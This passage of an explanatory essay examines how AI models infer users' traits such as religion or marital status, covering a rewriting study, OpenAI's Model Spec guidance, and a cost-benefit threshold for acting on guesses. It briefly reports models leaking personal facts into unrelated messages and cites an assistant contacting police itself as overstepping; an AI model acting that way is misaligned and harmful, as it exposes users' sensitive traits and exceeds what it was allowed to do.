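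Some participants' wrong answers may have reflected good judgement. The comment "Finally mastered sorting laundry correctly!" was counted as revealing that its author was single. A participant who doubted this was marked wrong, even though many married people also struggle with laundry. To predict what a model will infer, people also have to predict its stereotypes, which is hard if they don't share them.

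Wang and colleagues then told participants which attribute the comment revealed and asked them to rewrite the comment so that a model could no longer infer it. About 28% of the rewrites worked. With the same information and a simple prompt, 50% of ChatGPT's rewrites worked. For Rescriber, a tool that removes explicit personal details, the rate was 24% when it replaced those details with placeholders and 12% when it made them vaguer. Rescriber's figures exclude the 22% of comments in which it found nothing to remove.

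A rewrite hid a trait only if it removed the clue that revealed it. One participant changed "MBA" to "my degree", which hid the author's level of education. Another kept "MBA" and deleted a different word, which hid nothing. When Rescriber changed "my wife" to "a family member", the model still inferred that the author was married, because people with families often are.

Paraphrasing was the most popular approach and the least effective. In a sample of 124 rewrites, it worked 37% of the time, while making the text more ambiguous worked 71% of the time. Only 28% of all rewrites succeeded, but the researchers tried to include equal numbers of successes and failures in the sample, so both figures are too high for rewrites in general. If the sample was evenly split, correcting for this gives about 18% for paraphrasing and 49% for ambiguity. The ambiguity estimate is based on only about 14 rewrites.

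The participants were editing invented comments about other people, and they knew that the study concerned privacy. They might try harder to protect their own secrets, but in daily life they would also have to notice the risk without being alerted to it. The study did not cover religion, sexual orientation or health.

Rewriting a question can remove information the assistant needs, and the study's measure of similar meaning may miss this loss. If the Leeds user deleted the word "fasting", the question would reveal much less, but the assistant would give ordinary advice about headaches.

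People are mostly cautious about disclosing sensitive details outright. *From Awareness to Practice*, by Gumusel, Yan and Otenen, surveyed 267 chatbot users in the United States, recruited through social media and personal contacts. They were wary of sharing card numbers, social security numbers and phone numbers, but more willing to share their preferences. This is a sensible defence against fraud but does little against inference, since the Facebook study predicted sexual orientation largely from people's tastes in music and television.

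### What OpenAI tells its models

If users cannot reliably prevent a guess, how the assistant acts on it matters a great deal. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, instructs them in its October 2025 edition to "weigh the cost of incorrect assumptions against the inconvenience of asking the user". It illustrates this with sample requests and replies.

If a user wants to know what to ask "my nurse" before a procedure, a reply that refers to the nurse as "her" breaks the guidance. Most nurses are women, so the guess would usually be right, but it would add nothing to the answer. For a question about colleges in Rochester, OpenAI prefers a reply that assumes Rochester, New York, and invites a correction. For a question about "the giants", which could mean several sports teams, the model should ask which one, unless its memory records that the user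 supports the San Francisco Giants.

In another example, a user who is fed up with their job wants help with a resignation letter. The preferred reply first reminds them that they have been saving for a home and want a stable income. The reminder could prevent an expensive mistake if the stored goal is still current. If the user has already bought the home or has a new job lined up, they will find it irritating to be lectured based on old information.

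OpenAI wants its models to act on much weaker evidence when someone may be in danger. If a user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy rope, the model should express concern and point to a crisis line, although the user has not mentioned suicide. Naming a hardware shop counts as a violation even if the reply is sympathetic. But there are limits to how far the model should go. When a user is frightened by someone lingering outside their home, a reply in which the assistant contacts the police itself is marked "Overstepping". (OpenAI's human reviewers can still refer some cases to the police.)

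Other rules limit how a model may use a trait even when there is no doubt about it. A model should give the same mark to the same mathematical proof whether the student is called Mike or Maria. If a 41-year-old father asks the model to change his mind about a candidate, it can offer general arguments and facts relevant to parents, but should not tailor the persuasion to him. These rules have the highest level of authority, so neither users nor developers can override them. The guidance on assumptions has the lowest level of authority, and a model may set it aside because of context or the user's history.

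The document's main privacy rule concerns requests for information about people, such as a mayor's personal phone number, rather than guesses about the user. ConductAtlas, an archive of company terms, quotes a clause in OpenAI's privacy policy that seems more relevant. In it, the company says it does not process sensitive personal data "for the purposes of inferring characteristics about a consumer". Taken literally, this covers inferences from sensitive data but doesn't clearly cover sensitive traits inferred from ordinary data, such as religion from a question about headaches.

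OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* lists later updates to the Model Spec in December 2025 and August 2026. Both dealt largely with teenagers, and neither summary mentions a change to the guidance on assumptions. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as partly a target, so the Spec is better evidence of what OpenAI intends than of what ChatGPT does.

Models do bring up personal facts where they don't belong, as in the tests where they applied a speaker's details to someone else or hinted at a user's sensitive trait in a routine message. The Reflective Layer paper cites earlier work in which models applied contextual integrity poorly on their own but did better when prompted to reason through each part of it. An assistant booking a hotel could therefore check who will read the message and what that person needs to know before mentioning medical supplies.

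### A rule for acting on a guess

Decision theory offers a more exact version of OpenAI's instruction to weigh costs. Suppose that acting on a correct guess brings a benefit *B*, and acting on a wrong one has a cost *C*, both compared with doing nothing. If the guess is right with probability *p*, the average gain from acting is:

*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *C*

This is positive when:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *B*)

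The right-hand side is the threshold for acting. It is low when the action could help a lot and a wrong guess would do little harm, and high when a wrong guess would do serious harm. The values in this table are invented.

| Action | Cost if wrong | Benefit if right | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offer a helpline number | 1 | 50 | 2% |
| Call the police | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Leave the pork out of a recipe unasked | 4 | 1 | 80% |

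About 12% of the assumed crisis detector's flags were correct. At that probability, offering a helpline gains about 5 on average, while calling the police loses 82. The assistant should therefore offer a helpline even though its guess is probably wrong, but it should not call the police. By the same logic, Anthropic prefers offering unneeded help to missing someone in danger.

The result depends on the values. Someone who sets the benefit of a police visit at 1,000, because it might save a life, gets a threshold of 9% and should apparently call. But the rule compares calling only with doing nothing. If a helpline or a message to a trusted contact would achieve much of the same benefit, the calculation should count only the extra benefit of a police visit. Police who received a call for every false flag would also soon stop taking the calls seriously.

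Suppose the dinner host from the invented town later asks how to make carbonara. Leaving out the bacon saves a Muslim user only one follow-up message, while anyone else gets a worse carbonara and may realise that the assistant has labelled them Muslim. The host had asked about both fasting hours and halal recipes, which put the probability that they are Muslim at 53%. That is well below the 80% threshold for leaving out the bacon, so the assistant should keep it. An assistant that wrongly treated the two questions as independent would put the probability at 95% and remove the bacon.

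A correct guess can also do harm. An assistant that correctly guesses a teenager is gay and mentions it could put them in danger if they haven't come out and share a computer with their parents. The benefit *B* is then negative, so acting on the guess isn't justified at any probability, and a more accurate model would do more damage. For traits such as sexual orientation and religion, an assistant needs to consider what would happen if its guess were right before considering how likely the guess is to be right.

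### Ways to answer without settling the guess

An assistant usually has better choices than acting on a guess or ignoring it. For example, the right answer to the Leeds user's question about headaches depends on the kind of fast. Drinking water through the day is sound advice for many dieters but useless to someone keeping the Ramadan fast, which excludes water as well as food.

| Option | What the assistant does | Main drawback |
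|---|---|---|
| Answer the question as asked | Gives general advice, such as cutting down on coffee beforehand | May omit the most useful advice |
| Ask the user | Asks whether the fast allows water | Costs the user another message |
| Offer several versions | Gives advice for fasts with and without water | Makes the answer longer |
| Use only stated facts | Takes account of the twelve hours and the job, but not the guess | Stated facts may be out of date or about someone else |
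| Abstain | Assigns the user no religion | Still has to choose one of the other replies |

Offering two versions works best here. It takes an extra sentence or two, helps the user whatever their religion, and does not reveal the assistant's guess to anyone looking over the user's shoulder.

If the assistant asks a question, it should ask for the fact that changes the answer. "Does your fast allow water?" is more useful and less intrusive than "Are you Muslim?", since some Muslims are not fasting and non-Muslims may also avoid water. Stating an assumption for the user to correct, as OpenAI recommends for Rochester, works badly for sensitive traits, because a reply that begins by assuming the user is Muslim reveals the guess before the user can correct it.

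Asking is worthwhile when the probability that the answer will help, multiplied by the benefit, exceeds the burden of asking. In the carbonara example, suppose the benefit is 1 and the burden of a question about diet is 0.1. The assistant should ask if the probability is 53%, because the average benefit is then 0.53, but it should just give the recipe at the town's base rate of 2%, where the average benefit is 0.02. A line at the end about replacing the bacon would bother the user less than the question and would help people who avoid pork for any reason.

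Limiting stored notes to facts the user has stated is a good default. A user who has asked the assistant to remember that they are vegetarian should get vegetarian recipes without having to repeat it. This default would have prevented several of the mistakes in the Reflective Layer study, but only if the assistant could tell a statement about the user from a pasted job advert.

Adding a sentence to the prompt stopped most models from labelling users without evidence, but steering a model's activations towards "no information" mostly failed. An assistant can therefore decline to name a user's religion while a guess about it still affects the reply.

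Answering only the literal question can be dangerous when the evidence points to a crisis, as in the rope example, so the assistant should act on its guess without waiting for certainty. It can still ask whether the user is safe, and someone who wanted the rope for a washing line can easily say so.

### The case for personalising, and the case against

The best argument for personalising is that a standard answer usually suits the majority. An assistant that never considers who is asking will tell a Muslim to drink water at noon during Ramadan, or quote a price in dollars to someone who has been writing about rent in Lagos. People with less common needs then have to explain them in every conversation, which is tiring and makes them disclose more about themselves.

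Offering several versions answers much of this argument, but it works only when there are few versions. Career advice can depend on age, income, country, health and family, and no useful reply can cover every combination. Asking one or two questions is often better than guessing then, since the user probably knows which facts matter. Some guessing is unavoidable, because an assistant has to choose a language, a level of detail and some examples before it knows much about the user.

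The case against personalising is that wrong guesses affect some groups more than others. In the donated ChatGPT histories, the model misjudged women's gender far more often than men's. If an assistant used such guesses to choose examples or suggest careers, women would more often get answers that didn't suit them. They might never find out, because they wouldn't see the answer they would have received otherwise.

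Defenders of personalisation can reply that companies could show users the guesses. Participants in the Reflective Layer study wanted to correct wrong guesses, limit who could use accurate ones and let temporary ones expire. Seeing the messages behind each guess helped them decide which to do. These controls would improve replies and protect privacy, since a wrong guess harms both. But using them would take effort, and people who rarely read privacy policies may not regularly review a list of guesses.

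A visible list lets users check the guesses a model has stored, but not those it forms during a reply and then discards. Users can more easily deal with a wrong guess of this second kind when it adds something to the reply than when it leaves something out. If the assistant wrongly guesses that the Leeds user is keeping Ramadan and adds a line about eating before dawn, the user, who is in fact dieting, can skip that line. But a woman can't tell that the assistant left engineering off her list of careers because it wrongly guessed she wasn't interested.
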